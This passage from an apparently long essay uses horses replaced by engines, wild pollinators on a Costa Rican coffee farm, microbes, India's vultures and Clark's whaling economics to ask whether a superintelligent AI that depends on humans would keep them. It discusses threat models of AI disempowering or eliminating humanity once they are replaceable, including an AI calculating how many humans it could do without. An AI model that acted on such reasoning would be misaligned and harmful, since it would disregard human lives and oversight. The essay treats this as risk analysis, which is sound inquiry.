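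American cities in 1872 were much closer to the second case. More locomotives would only have left more freight at the depot, waiting for horses to haul it. The *Dubuque Herald* was therefore right that people couldn't do without horses, given the engines they had. But the lorry and the tractor were new kinds of K with a much higher elasticity, and nobody could have predicted that from how badly oxen and steam engines did in New York.

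An agent that can invent new kinds of K, rather than only build more of the kinds it has, can raise the elasticity. So if an AI could not manage without humans with present machines, we could infer very little about how long that would remain true, especially if the AI were better than us at inventing machines. Invention can be slow. Engineers had built steam tractors by the 1870s, but it took another fifty years to produce a tractor that could do most of a horse's field work. Some contributions may also be irreplaceable, and we can't use the formula to identify them.

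The formula is partly good news for whoever is in the position of N, because more engines make each horse more valuable. With σ = 2, a second unit of horses raises output by about 0.46 when there is one unit of engines and by about 0.66 when there are four. This is roughly what happened with the railways. But it assumes that the owner always has a use for more output. A farmer with a hundred acres has a limited amount to plough, and if he can use an output of only 1, then with four units of engines the horses add nothing. Lowenstein doubts that trade between humans and AI would protect humans from the same pressure, even if each side did what it was relatively best at.

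### The horses that are left

Horses didn't die out when engines replaced them, so an obvious objection is that AI might keep humans around too. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who warn that a race to superintelligence would probably end in human extinction, respond in *But we still have horses. Why wouldn’t AI keep us around?*. They say that a few horses stayed useful and that people kept others because they loved them. Humans would therefore have to stay useful to an AI, or it would have to care about them in particular. They expect neither, because an AI could find more efficient uses for the matter and energy that people are made of.

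They are broadly right about the horses. Olmstead and Rhode cite a government survey that counted 5.3 million horses and other equines at the start of 1999, and say that people kept almost all of them for recreation. In its 2015 study, USDA found that most places with horses were farms, ranches or homes that kept them for personal use. Personal use can include herding cattle, so these horses weren't necessarily all pets. Kilby also mentions police horses, carriage horses, Amish farm horses and the horses that Native American tribes use for stock work, but most horses no longer work.

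Its size is harder to establish. Kilby compares three counts. The American Horse Council's foundation counted 9.2 million horses in 2003, the vets' association counted 5.1 million in 2001, and the agricultural census counted 3.75 million horses, ponies, mules and donkeys in 2002. The census covers only places that produce at least $1,000 worth of farm goods a year, so it misses many horses in back fields. The Horse Council is a lobbying group and benefits from a large number, though Kilby thinks its count is the most complete. The USDA counted 3.6 million horses and ponies on farms in 2012, down from 4.0 million in 2007.

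By any of these counts there are more horses now than in 1960, and by the highest there are about a third as many as at the peak. People's liking for horses saved some of them and brought their numbers back up. This should encourage anyone who expects an AI to be fond of people, though the recovery came too late for the carriage horses in the memoir.

I have two reservations about Yudkowsky and Soares's answer. First, they describe a "massive upsurge in death", but breeding records suggest that much of the collapse came from people breeding fewer horses. An AI that let humanity dwindle in that way would be less violent than one that killed everyone, though few people would find that very comforting. Second, they say that the remaining horses are there "because we like them", which could mean that people like horses or that they like riding. Riding schools, for example, still keep horses for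 the work they do. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that the number of real horses would have fallen even further if people could buy artificial ones that were cheaper, more loving and more fun to ride, but anyone who wanted horses to exist for their own sake would still want to keep the real ones.

Wild horses on federal land do hardly any work, but some Americans evidently want to keep them. Until the 1960s, people could take them for pet food or shoot them to save the grass for cattle. Congress protected them in 1971, and in 2005 the government spent $39.6 million on its programme for wild horses and donkeys, about half of it on looking after animals it had removed from the range. But lifetime care for the ones nobody would adopt was expensive, and a law passed in December 2004 allowed the government to sell them without restrictions. Lowenstein similarly says that people in the 1920s were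 fond of working horses, but not fond enough to keep setting aside so much land for their feed.

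## Wild pollinators on a Costa Rican coffee farm

Wild bees, unlike farm horses, find their own food, but they also need land, since many nest in forest that somebody could clear. Ricketts, Daily and colleagues (2004), in *Economic value of tropical forest to coffee production*, calculated what such a forest was worth to the neighbouring farm, to learn whether economic forces could help conserve wildlife.

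### What the bees added to the harvest

The farm, Finca Santa Fe, covered 1,065 hectares of Costa Rica's Valle General. It grew *Coffea arabica*, which can pollinate itself but yields more when bees visit. Nobody kept bees in the area. The main visitors to the flowers were feral honeybees and ten native species of stingless bee. Ricketts had already found that fewer bees reached coffee farther from the forest.

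In 2001 the researchers picked twelve sites at three distances from the forest: within 100 metres, 700 to 800 metres away, and 1,400 to 1,600 metres away. At each site they chose five healthy plants and four similar branches on each plant. They pollinated every flower on some randomly chosen branches by hand, using pollen from nearby plants, and left the other branches to the bees. If the extra pollen improved the crop at a site, the bees there had not been pollinating the plants fully.

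Hand pollination brought no improvement at the near and middle sites. At the far sites, it made the seeds 8.3 per cent heavier and raised the share of flowers that set fruit by 11.5 per cent. Together, these gains imply a 20.8 per cent higher yield (1.083 × 1.115). Hand pollination also produced 27 per cent fewer peaberries, the small misshapen beans that form when one of a flower's two ovules fails. The researchers concluded that forest bees were already providing these benefits free to the farm's coffee within about a kilometre of the forest.

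Data from the far sites cover only one year, because in 2002 the farm's managers were thinking of abandoning its northern section. The evidence that distance mattered was much stronger for seed weight (p < 0.0001) than for fruit set (p = 0.07).

To turn coffee into dollars, the researchers looked at two patches of forest on the farm's border, of 46 and 111 hectares. About 480 hectares of the farm lay within a kilometre of these patches and more than a kilometre from any other sizeable patch. This land produced an extra 3.7 fanegas per hectare (a fanega is 200 litres of coffee berries), and each fanega earned the farm $34.75 after harvest costs:

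480 × 3.7 × $34.75 = $61,716 a year

That was 7 per cent of the farm's income in 2000–2003. Cattle pasture on the same 157 hectares would have earned about $24,000 a year and sugar cane about $130,000, though land that is still forested tends to be worse for farming. Costa Rica's conservation programme would have paid the forest's owners roughly $6,600, while Finca Santa Fe, which did not own the forest, paid them nothing.

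The calculation assumes that patches smaller than 20 hectares supply no useful bees. If patches of any size can supply them, only 235 hectares of the farm depend solely on the two large patches, and the value of those two patches drops to $30,000. Bees from the large patches would do the same amount of pollinating in either case, but the farm would lose less without them if bees also came from smaller patches nearby.

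### The switch to pineapple

In "Selling out on nature", a 2006 commentary in *Nature*, the Stanford University biologist Douglas McCauley reported that Finca Santa Fe cleared its coffee and planted pineapple shortly after the study ended (quoted in the blog post *The value of nature*, 2006). He thought a slump in coffee prices was probably to blame. Pineapple growers don't need pollinators, so McCauley reasoned that the value of the forest's pollinators had dropped from $60,000 a year to zero over several years.

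The switch is consistent with other evidence. Coffee prices were already low during the study, and the managers were thinking of giving up part of the farm. *Environmental populism in Central America* (León Araya, 2018) reports that Costa Rica's pineapple area has grown by more than 1,000 per cent since the mid-1990s.

But McCauley inferred the figure of zero, and it holds only for this farm. Ricketts and colleagues mention several other coffee farms around the same forest patches, and the bees may have kept pollinating those. The forest's owners lost no income from the switch, because nobody had been paying them for the bees. The switch removed a possible reason for Finca Santa Fe to start paying them.

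Finca Santa Fe stopped needing the bees' work when it switched from coffee to pineapple, whereas farms that replaced horses with tractors still needed the same work done. The substitution formula for horses and engines omits this possibility because it assumes that people keep wanting the same output. A contribution that nobody could replace may therefore still lose all its value if whoever needs it finds something else to do. While the farm grew coffee, the forest's owners had some leverage because they could have threatened to fell the trees. The bees had none, and the switch to pineapple would have ended the owners' leverage too.

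### Total and marginal value

A farmer can also depend completely on something and have no reason to want more of it. Wind pollinates wheat, rice and maize, which feed much of the world. But price, Sagoff (2008) writes in *On the Economic Value of Ecosystem Services*, is "a measure of scarcity not dependency". He points out that nobody in Kansas would hire a man to blow pollen around the fields with bellows. The fields already have all the wind they can use.

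An invented example shows how much total and marginal value can differ. Suppose an orchard's crop is worth $1,000,000 a year with full pollination and nothing without bees. Ten equal patches of woodland surround the orchard. Bees from one patch can pollinate half the flowers, and bees from each additional patch can pollinate half of the remaining flowers.

| Patches kept | Value of the crop | Added by the last patch |
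|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| 2 | $750,000 | $250,000 |
| 4 | $937,500 | $62,500 |
| 7 | $992,188 | $7,813 |
| 8 | $996,094 | $3,906 |
| 10 | $999,023 | $977 |

This grower would be ruined without the woodland, but the tenth patch adds less than $1,000 a year. If a cleared patch could earn $5,000 as cropland, a grower who cared only about money would keep seven patches and clear three.

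Someone could easily misprice the woodland in this example. Valuing each of the ten patches at the $500,000 that the first one adds gives $5 million, five times what the whole crop is worth. Valuing each at $977 gives less than $10,000, even though the grower can't do without the woodland.

In 1997 Robert Costanza and colleagues estimated that the world's ecosystem services, the benefits people get from ecosystems, were worth about $33 trillion. The economist David Simpson thinks they went wrong by ignoring marginal value, the value of having slightly more or less of something. As he explains in *Putting a Price on Ecosystem Services* (2016), they took values measured in particular places and applied them to all similar ecosystems on Earth. Another economist, Michael Toman, called the result "a serious underestimate of infinity". People could not live without ecosystems, so the total has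 no sensible price, but this does not mean every hectare is precious. Simpson makes the same point about a southeastern blueberry bee, which may pollinate $20 worth of blueberries in her lifetime. If she died, other bees would visit most of those flowers.

Real habitat may not lose its value as smoothly as the woodland in the table. Near Finca Santa Fe, a 32-hectare patch supplied plenty of bees but an 18-hectare riverside strip did not, so an owner who cleared a little more of a patch might lose most of its bees at once. Sagoff allows an exception for the global climate, which he calls a "lumpy" good because people can only protect the whole system or lose it. The calculation is also useless to people who don't know what they rely on, as was the case with India's vultures.

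### Renting bees for almonds

California's almond growers need bees too, and they can rent them. Lorries bring a large share of America's commercial honeybee colonies to the state every February, then take them to other crops after the almonds have flowered. Some biologists have suggested that growers set aside land for native bees instead. In the Breakthrough Institute's *The Trouble with Ecosystem Services*, Simpson notes that land in almond country can sell for $25,000 an acre or more, while renting bees costs about $450 per acre of almonds a year. He concludes that a grower would take "not much" of that land out of production to save the rent.

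The two prices are not quite comparable, because a grower buys land once but rents bees every year. If the money tied up in land could earn 5 per cent elsewhere, an acre of habitat costs $1,250 a year. It would pay for itself if its bees saved the rent on about three acres of almonds, which doesn't sound impossible. Simpson himself estimates that a grower might give native pollinators at most about one-eighth of the land, under assumptions he considers very generous. That could matter a good deal to the bees, but at least seven-eighths of the land would still be orchard.

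The Wonderful Company, a large grower that was spending $10 million a year on renting honeybees, tried raising a native species, the blue orchard bee. It weeded eight hectares, planted the flowers these bees like best, netted the whole area and kept out the mice and toads that eat the bees. It also started breeding a strain that would not stray. Simpson wonders whether to call this natural habitat or a new kind of livestock. The company gave up in 2018, after eight years.

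Hired bees may even make matters worse for wild ones. *Pesticides and bees* models a farm where pesticides harm the wild bees. Poor harvests would normally push the farmer to look after them, but commercial bees keep the harvest up and hide the loss. The farmer may then make the most money by providing no habitat and letting the wild bees die out locally. *Ecological-economic modelling of interactions between wild and commercial bees and pesticide use* (Kleczkowski, 2015) also finds that bringing in commercial bees can lead to the local extinction of wild ones. Both results come from models rather than observations of real farms, but they show how a substitute can weaken the incentive to protect the original supplier while that supplier is still useful.

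### Should conservation rest on usefulness?

McCauley concluded from Finca Santa Fe that conservationists were making a mistake by appealing to ecosystem services, because the history of technology is one of "producing artificial substitutes for what we once obtained from nature". He also argued that nature harms people, for instance when wild animals kill them or wetlands spread disease, and that an honest account of its benefits would have to subtract these harms. He wanted people to protect nature because its intrinsic value makes it priceless. In a passage quoted in another blog post, *Ecosystem Disservices* (2006), he compares the economic case for conservation to telling civil-rights campaigners that they should have argued for racial integration on economic grounds.

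His worry has a good historical precedent. Researchers published more than 1,000 works of "economic ornithology", most of them between 1880 and 1920, calculating what birds were worth to farmers. *Betting against Human Ingenuity* (Kronenberg, 2015) describes how their case collapsed. It had relied mainly on the pests that birds eat, and from the 1930s industrial pesticides killed pests more cheaply and effectively. People went on protecting birds, but for less utilitarian reasons. They learned only later that pesticides were also harming birds, people and ecosystems, and the comparison had left out this harm. So the birds' services may have been worth more than farmers thought when they switched.

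Costanza, Walter Reid and Peter Kareiva were among those who answered McCauley in *Nature*, and they wanted conservationists to use both kinds of argument. Costanza and colleagues later added that restoring ecosystems for their services itself uses human ingenuity, and often works better than hard engineering. Their side's best-known success story is New York City, which is supposed to have protected the Catskill watershed because natural habitat would purify its water. Sagoff calls this story a fiction and points out that the city has chlorinated its water since the 1920s, partly because wild animals in the watershed contaminate it.

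Justus and colleagues have a different objection to McCauley. They doubt that intrinsic value can guide choices, since conservationists have limited money and must often sacrifice one thing to protect another. They may have to cull a species to preserve its ecosystem, for example. If both have intrinsic value, conservationists still have to decide how much each counts, and Justus and colleagues find no accepted way of doing so. Infinite value, which McCauley claimed for nature, would make the problem worse. Suppose the 46-hectare and 111-hectare patches at Finca Santa Fe were each infinitely valuable. If we could save only one, we would have no reason to choose the larger, and we would have to save either of them even if it meant giving up every school and hospital in Costa Rica.

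This is a strong objection to infinite value, but wanting something for its own sake doesn't commit anyone to valuing it infinitely. Parents love their children for their own sakes and still decide how much to spend on each. Justus and colleagues also accept that market prices alone are a poor guide to conservation, and they use "instrumental" so broadly that someone who valued a forest as an end could accept much of their case for keeping it.

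### Norton's convergence hypothesis

The philosopher Bryan Norton suggests that the two sides may not need to resolve their disagreement. According to his convergence hypothesis, people who take a broad, long-term view of human interests will favour the same policies as people who respect nature for its own sake.

Coffee farming offers some support for this. *Conservation. The value of valuing nature* cites research on Costa Rican coffee farms where keeping patches of forest doubled birds' control of a beetle that bores into coffee berries. *Optimal restoration for pollination services increases forest cover while doubling agricultural profits* models restoring forest in a coffee landscape and finds gains for both farmers and forest. But the model assumes that bees recover completely within 40 years, and farmers would gain only while they kept growing coffee.

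Other evidence counts against a simple version of the hypothesis. *Delivery of crop pollination services is an insufficient argument for wild pollinator conservation* compares the wild bees that visit crops in different parts of the world. Everywhere, a few common species make most of the visits, and threatened species rarely appear. The common species also survive the spread of farming, and simple measures often increase their numbers. So people who wanted better harvests would spend their money on different species from people who wanted to save rare bees. At the site studied in *Rapid assessment of insect pollination services to inform decision-making*, ploughing up the land would have earned more than maintaining it for its pollinators.

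Norton could fairly reply that harvests are only a small part of human interests, and that a less common bee might become important if the climate changed. *Rapid assessment* also says that the less common pollinators help keep pollination stable over time. Sagoff's examples are harder to answer. The aurochs, the wild ancestor of cattle, went extinct without any apparent harm to the beef industry, and the eastern forests survived when the American chestnut almost disappeared. People did lose something, such as the chance to see or study these species. But the more such losses we count as harms to human interests, the harder it becomes to imagine a case that would prove Norton wrong. If wanting a beetle to exist counts as a human interest, the two sides will agree about the beetle only because one side's reasons now include the other's.

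Even if the hypothesis is true, it is about human interests, and it need not hold for a being that had no use for crops or clean water. It also concerns what people do, not why they do it. Suppose Finca Santa Fe had owned its forest and kept it for the bees, while a neighbour kept a similar forest out of respect for the things living there. After planting pineapple, a very far-sighted manager might have left the farm's trees standing for a few years in case coffee recovered. After that, only the neighbour would still have had their original reason to keep a forest.

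## Microbes and India's vultures, on which people relied without noticing

People depend far more completely on microbes than on bees. Farmers would have no harvests at all without microbes, whereas losing bees would cut only part of some harvests. Yet nobody had seen a microbe before the 1670s, while coffee growers can see the bees on their flowers.

### Oxygen, nitrogen and the gut

About three billion years ago, the ancestors of today's cyanobacteria, microbes that live by photosynthesis, began putting oxygen into the air. Humans wouldn't exist without them, according to an article from the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution. Yet before 1970 scientists thought cyanobacteria were fairly unimportant in the modern oceans.

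Drifting marine life, most of it single-celled, does roughly half of the world's photosynthesis. Its most numerous member is *Prochlorococcus*, a cyanobacterium about a thousandth of a millimetre across, which Penny Chisholm of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and her colleagues discovered only in the mid-1980s. In *Unveiling Prochlorococcus*, Chisholm (2011) recalls that they named it in the belief that it was a forerunner of chloroplasts, the parts of plant cells that carry out photosynthesis, and regretted the name when DNA showed that the two were not closely related.

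Estimates of how much oxygen *Prochlorococcus* makes vary. Science Friday's *The Invisible Forest Under The Sea* gives 10 per cent, which could mean a tenth of the ocean's output or a tenth of the world's. National Catholic Reporter's *Meet Prochlorococcus* says up to a fifth of the world's, and MIT Energy Initiative's *Chisholm sees big impacts from small sources* says only "a significant fraction". These are shares of the oxygen that living things produce, most of which other living things soon use up. The air already holds enough oxygen for thousands of years, so if *Prochlorococcus* vanished, people would feel the damage to ocean food chains long before oxygen ran short.

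Microbes also supply nitrogen in a form that plants can use. Air is 78 per cent nitrogen, but plants need it combined with other elements, for instance as ammonia. Until the twentieth century, nearly all of this usable nitrogen came from bacteria, some of them living in the roots of peas, beans and clover. Then the German chemist Fritz Haber made ammonia from nitrogen and hydrogen under high pressure, and by 1913 Carl Bosch had adapted his method for industry. Factories now fix more than 100 million tonnes of nitrogen a year, about as much as all the bacteria on land do. By common estimates, fertiliser made from it feeds nearly half of the world's people.

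The Haber-Bosch process only partly replaces nitrogen-fixing bacteria, because forests and oceans still rely on them, and so does anyone who eats wild fish. When tractors replaced farm horses, farmers stopped paying to feed the horses and their numbers fell. The Haber-Bosch process did not cause a similar decline in the bacteria, because nobody had been paying to keep them alive.

The human gut holds about 38 trillion bacteria, roughly the number of human cells in the body. They break down fibre that people can't digest, make vitamin K and some B vitamins, and help keep out more dangerous microbes. Laboratory mice raised without bacteria can live on sterile food with added vitamins, so people could perhaps replace some of what gut bacteria do, though few would want to live that way.

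### Cockell's case for microbes

People have very little regard for microbes, despite depending on them this much. In *The Moral Status of Alien Microbes, Plus a Thought about Artificial Life* (2022), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel observes that there is no movement for microbe rights and virtually no one feels guilty about taking an antibiotic. He also says that if we found microbes on Mars or one of the icy moons, we presumably shouldn't casually destroy them. If most people agree, they would be more careful with microbes that do nothing for them than with the ones that keep them alive.

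Laws and regulations follow a similar pattern. According to *Overwhelming complexity*, an article on microbial governance, most deliberate interventions since the nineteenth century have dealt with either the about 1,400 species that cause disease, which make up less than 1 per cent of microbial diversity, or the microbes that industry uses. When antibiotics have let a dangerous infection take hold, doctors sometimes restore gut bacteria by transplanting stool from a healthy donor, but they do this for the patient's sake.

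In *The rights of microbes* (2004), the astrobiologist Charles Cockell argued that people should formally recognise microbes' intrinsic worth as well as their usefulness. He wrote that there is life without lions, but there can be no higher life without microbes. This is an excellent argument that microbes are useful, but using it to argue for their intrinsic worth would repeat the mistake Moore described, of inferring worth from necessity.

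Cockell gave a different argument a year later. *The value of microorganisms* (2005) bases microbes' intrinsic value on conation, which roughly means striving. A bacterium that swims towards sugar and away from poison seems to have ends of its own. This argument doesn't rely on dependence, since a microbe that nobody needed could strive just as much.

But it isn't clear that bacteria strive in any sense that matters morally. A thermostat also acts to bring about a particular state, and nobody owes it anything. Cockell could reply that a thermostat serves its owner's ends, whereas a bacterium keeps itself alive. That is a real difference, but if neither feels anything, it's hard to see why we should care about one more than the other.

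Cockell's principle is also difficult to apply. Washing our hands kills bacteria, and by one estimate viruses kill about half of the world's bacteria every few days. Cockell accepts that nobody could protect individual microbes, and writes that the ethic "can only be regulative" for them (Cockell 2005), which seems to mean that it is an ideal to bear in mind. In practice he wants people to protect microbial communities and ecosystems. Cockell and Jones, in *Advancing the case for microbial conservation*, call the question of intrinsic value an "unresolved argument" and also appeal to what microbes do for the Earth's chemical cycles and for industry. Bossert and Höll (2025), in *On the values of microbes*, consider the further possibility that microbes have value through their relationships with people and other life.

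Hardly anyone values microbes for their own sake, which counts against the claim that needing something leads people to value it that way. Someone who accepts the argument from dependence could object that microbes are an unfair test, because kindness aims at a being's welfare, and nobody can be kind to a bacterium if nothing can go well or badly for it. Some philosophers would disagree, because they think water is good for an oak even though the oak feels nothing. Even if bacteria have no welfare, people could still value them, just as they can want a painting or a rare orchid to survive.

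The example of antibiotics counts for much less against the claim that needing something leads to kindness. Humans do have welfare, and a superintelligence would presumably know that, so we can't infer from our use of antibiotics how it would treat us. Vultures are a better test, because few people doubt that a bird's life can go badly.

### How a cattle drug killed India's vultures

India may once have had more than 50 million vultures. They eat only dead animals and can strip a cow to the bone within 40 minutes. Farmers relied on them to dispose of carcasses, because India has an enormous number of cattle, Hindus don't eat cows, and Muslims don't eat animals that have died without halal slaughter. Frank and Sudarshan (2024), in *The Social Costs of Keystone Species Collapse*, describe how the birds disappeared and try to measure how their loss affected people.

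Diclofenac is a common painkiller that people have used since the 1970s. When its patent expired in the early 1990s, Indian firms began making cheap versions, and by 1996 the injectable form cost less than half what it had in 1991. Farmers started giving the drug to their cattle in about 1994. It is harmless to cattle, but vultures that eat even small residues of it in a carcass develop kidney failure and die within weeks.

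Within a few years, the number of wild vultures fell by more than 95 per cent. Observers at Keoladeo National Park recorded 353 nesting pairs in 1984 and only half as many in 1996. Biologists elsewhere had seen similar losses but thought they were local. People blamed a new disease, pesticides and even deliberate poisoning by Western countries, and researchers did not identify diclofenac as the cause until 2004. Nobody knows exactly how many birds died. Frank and Sudarshan explain in their appendix that there were no large repeated surveys because people had always seen vultures as "too numerous to count". One small survey covered the same 70 stretches of road five times between 1992 and 2007 and showed roughly a thousandfold decline.

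### Whether people died as a result

Without vultures, carcasses rotted in the open or ended up in rivers. Dogs and rats ate some of the meat, but they leave flesh behind and spread diseases such as rabies. Frank and Sudarshan therefore expected more people to die in places that had lost more vultures.

Nobody had counted the birds, so the researchers used maps of where the three affected species lived. They classed 75 districts as highly suitable for vultures and 78 as less suitable, and compared death rates from 1988 to 2005. Their method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the less suitable districts from the change in the highly suitable ones. If deaths per 1,000 people had risen from 10 to 11 in the highly suitable districts and from 10 to 10.4 in the others, the estimated effect would be 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 deaths per 1,000. The method assumes that death rates in both groups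 would have changed by the same amount if the vultures had survived. The two groups did follow similar trends until 1993, then diverged.

The size of the estimate depends on what else the comparison allows for. These are the extra deaths in the vulture districts in 2000–2005:

| Districts | Also allows for | Extra deaths per 1,000 people | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 153 | Yearly changes in each region of India | 1.26 | 0.89 to 1.63 |
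| 153 | The same, plus a steady trend in each state | 0.48 | 0.17 to 0.79 |
| 150 | Any yearly change in each state | 0.40 | 0.09 to 0.71 |
| 324 | Regional changes and state trends, with less complete records | 0.26 | −0.03 to 0.55 |

Frank and Sudarshan prefer an estimate of 0.48 extra deaths per 1,000 people, an increase of 4.7 per cent on the national death rate of 10.2. They calculate that this means 104,386 extra deaths a year in a sample of 430 million people. Applying the rate to the whole sample would give about 206,000, so they have presumably counted only deaths in the vulture districts. Multiplying the 104,386 deaths by $665,000, a standard Indian value for a life, gives damages of $69.4 billion a year.

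Some of their other findings fit the explanation. Sales of rabies vaccine rose sharply after 1996, and in towns that lost vultures, faecal bacteria in water samples more than doubled. Deaths also rose more where there had been many livestock as well as many vultures, though this pattern becomes too weak to rely on once the comparison allows for any yearly change in each state.

The death records are a weak point because they miss about half of all deaths. If officials got better at recording deaths, the death rate would appear to rise even if no more people died. Dalvi, Ganu and colleagues reanalysed the data in *Did Vulture Decline Increase Death Rates in India?* (2024) and argue that this may have happened. Recorded deaths rose most where they had been lowest, and after correcting for this, they find no significant link with vultures. They also distrust the range maps. At least one of the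 three species had once lived throughout more than 80 per cent of districts, so they think hardly any vulture-free districts are available for comparison.

The pattern behind their correction doesn't prove that record-keeping improved, because when yearly figures are noisy, unusually low ones tend to be followed by higher ones anyway. Even if it did, better records would create a false effect only if they improved faster in the vulture districts. Dalvi and colleagues add that rabies was declining in India as a whole. But as Gerry McCartney replies in a review of their commentary, the vulture districts only had to do worse than the others for there to be an effect. He agrees that the vulture data are a major limitation, and adds that the death rates aren't adjusted for age, so they could diverge simply because one group of districts was ageing faster.

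Dalvi and colleagues accept that losing the vultures may have harmed people's health, and they support conserving the birds. The loss probably did cause some human deaths, but the estimate of 100,000 deaths a year deserves little weight.

### The ban, and the birds in 2025 and 2026

India banned diclofenac for animals in 2006, two years after scientists identified it as the cause of the vultures' decline. Many farmers kept using doses made for people, and in 2015 the government restricted human injections to single-dose packs. It has also banned three other painkillers for animals. A safer drug, meloxicam, costs about the same, but it takes around four hours to work in cattle, while diclofenac takes 15 minutes. A farmer who treats a sick cow with diclofenac gets all the benefit of its speed, but almost all the harm from a dead vulture falls on others.

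The bans have not brought the birds back. Down To Earth's *Vultures disappear from 72% of historical nesting sites, WII assessment reveals* reports a national survey that ran from February 2023 to January 2025. Vultures still used 120 of the 425 nesting sites known from earlier records, and the surveyors found 93 new ones. The decline appears to have levelled off since 2007, but the survey found no sign of significant recovery in the three main species. In March 2026, Hindustan Times' *Lest we forget Jatayu, the cleanliness soldier* reported that shops were still selling banned drugs under the counter. Researchers had tested only six of the 14 drugs of this kind on the market for safety in vultures.

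Other reports are more encouraging. ETV Bharat's *Vulture Count In Madhya Pradesh Doubles In A Decade, Reaches 14,000* (2026) repeats a claim by the state's forest department. Business Standard's *India's vultures stage comeback as captive-breeding efforts gather pace* (May 2026) says that breeding centres hold 740 birds and have released 110. Choudhary (2026), in *India’s vultures need not just conservation programmes but also protected landscapes*, describes a slow recovery still threatened by electrocution and toxic drugs. Numbers can rise in one well-protected state while changing little nationwide, and even 14,000 is a tiny fraction of 50 million. Herald Goa's *Vultures disappear from 72% of nesting sites* (2026) reports that India's environment minister was still calling for stronger conservation efforts in September 2026.

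### What people didn't know

Indian farmers knew that vultures ate their dead cattle, but they didn't know that the new drug diclofenac was killing the birds, and nobody knew what losing them might do to human health. So the farmers had a reason to avoid the drug but couldn't act on it, because dependence, however great, can't motivate people who don't notice it.

This limits what we can conclude from the case about the argument from dependence, because someone could accept the whole story and still believe that people look after what they know they need. To test that belief, we have to look at what people did after 2004.

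People acted mostly to protect the service vultures provide. On the cover of its 2020–2025 plan for conserving vultures, the government calls the vulture the most efficient soldier in the Clean India campaign. This is a reason to want carcasses cleared away, which a machine could also do. Frank and Sudarshan estimate that enough incinerators for India's dead cows would cost about $768 million a year. They call this extraordinarily expensive, though it is only about a ninetieth of their estimate of the damage. Someone also has to bring the carcasses to the incinerators, and one in Delhi stood idle for years because nobody did. Vultures fly to carcasses and clear them for free, which for now gives people a good reason to want them back. That reason would be much weaker if someone invented a cheap way to collect and burn dead cattle.

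Some people probably do care about the vultures themselves. The breeding programme now releases many of its birds in tiger reserves, where they can eat wild deer that nobody has treated with painkillers. Vultures there do little to clear a town's carcass dump. The reserves may only be a safe place to start, but people who wanted only clean streets would be unlikely to start there. But Frank and Sudarshan think affection alone would protect vultures poorly, because people find tigers and pandas more attractive. The vultures' usefulness may therefore protect them more than affection does.

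People have harmed species they relied on out of ignorance, but a superintelligence is less likely to do so for that reason than for others. An AI far better than humans at science would probably work out what kept it running, and it could test a new chemical on the species it relied on before spreading it across a country. It would still need data, since nobody in 1995 could have worked out how many vultures India had by reasoning alone. But if an AI harmed humans or the biosphere while it still needed them, it probably wouldn't be because it had failed to notice that need.

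That is only partly reassuring. An AI that understood its needs exactly would also know how many humans it could do without, just as the orchard owner could work out which patches of woodland to clear. It would know what replacing humans would take, too. Foresight does not always protect a useful species, as the history of whaling shows.

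## Whales, and when destroying a living resource pays its owner

Unlike the Indian farmers who used diclofenac, whalers knew that they were killing the animals their living depended on. Ignorance can't explain much of what they did, although the historian Jeremy Zallen told The New Republic that some told themselves whales were only getting harder to find. People usually blame short-sightedness or competition instead. Short-sighted whalers would want this year's profit too much to think about the next decade's. Competition could lead even whalers who planned ahead to kill too many, because nobody owned the whales and any whale they spared would probably go to a rival.

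Under both explanations, the argument from dependence might still hold for a superintelligence. It would plan far ahead, and if it were the only one, it would have no rivals. It might therefore look after a species that humans had been too hasty or too divided to save.

Colin Clark, a Canadian mathematician, showed in *Profit maximization and the extinction of animal species* (1973) that a sole owner with full foresight may do best by killing every last animal. This can happen if the species grows more slowly than money invested elsewhere, and if the last animals sell for more than they cost to catch. Munro and Sumaila (2015), in *On the Contributions of Colin Clark to Fisheries Economics*, recount how Clark refuted the economists Crutchfield and Zellner, who had argued in 1962 that a private owner would never fish a stock down below the level that gives the largest lasting catch, however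 impatient the owner was.

### Clark's rule

The owner of a whale can leave it to breed, or sell it and invest the money. To compare the two, we need to know how fast whales multiply. Clark's simplest model uses logistic growth:

F(x) = rx(1 − x/G)

Here x is the number of whales, G is the number the ocean can support, and r is their maximum growth rate, which they approach only when they are few. F(x) is the number of whales the stock gains in a year, and the owner can take that many every year without shrinking the stock. The gain is small when there are few whales to breed or when the ocean is nearly full, and it is largest when x is half of G.

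Suppose that whales cost nothing to catch, that each sells for a price p, and that money earns interest at a rate δ. Killing one more whale brings in p today. It also changes the yearly catch, by an amount F′(x), the slope of the growth curve. An income of pF′(x) a year for ever is worth pF′(x)/δ today, so the owner gains by killing the whale whenever p is greater than pF′(x)/δ. The price appears on both sides and cancels out, and the owner keeps killing until

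F′(x) = r(1 − 2x/G) = δ

Solving for x gives the number of whales worth keeping:

x = (G/2)(1 − δ/r)

If δ is at least r, the calculated number of whales to keep is zero or less, so the owner makes the most money by killing them all. The price doesn't change this number, so an owner who gets twice as much for each whale has no reason to keep more.

Suppose an ocean holds 100,000 whales, the most it can support, with a maximum growth rate of 5 per cent a year and a price of 1 per whale. If the owner sells half of them at once, the other 50,000 yield 0.05 × 50,000 × 0.5 = 1,250 whales a year. At 10 per cent interest, that income is worth 12,500 today, so the whole plan is worth 62,500, less than the 100,000 from killing all the whales immediately. At 2 per cent interest, the same income is worth 62,500 and the plan is worth 112,500, so conserving half the whales is worth more than killing them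 all.

Half is not the best number to keep, though. The table gives the best plan at each interest rate, using Clark's rule.

| Interest rate | Whales kept | Yearly catch | Value of the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40,000 | 1,200 | 180,000 |
| 2% | 30,000 | 1,050 | 122,500 |
| 3% | 20,000 | 800 | 106,667 |
| 4% | 10,000 | 450 | 101,250 |
| 5% or more | 0 | 0 | 100,000 |

Even at 1 per cent, the owner keeps fewer than the 50,000 whales that would give the largest sustainable catch. Crutchfield and Zellner thought this could never happen. At 4 per cent, the owner keeps 10,000 whales but is only 1,250 better off than if they were all dead, so even a modest yearly cost of guarding them would make it more profitable to kill them all.

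Real whale populations may grow slightly faster than these. Most recovering populations of large whales have grown by around 6 per cent a year, and a few by more than 10 per cent. Clark also gave a stricter condition that allows for the cost of catching whales. Each living whale makes the others easier to find, and so cheaper to catch, which means extinction is certain to pay only if δ is more than twice r. For a species that grows at 6 per cent a year, money would therefore have to earn more than 12 per cent a year before wiping the species out was certain to pay its owner.

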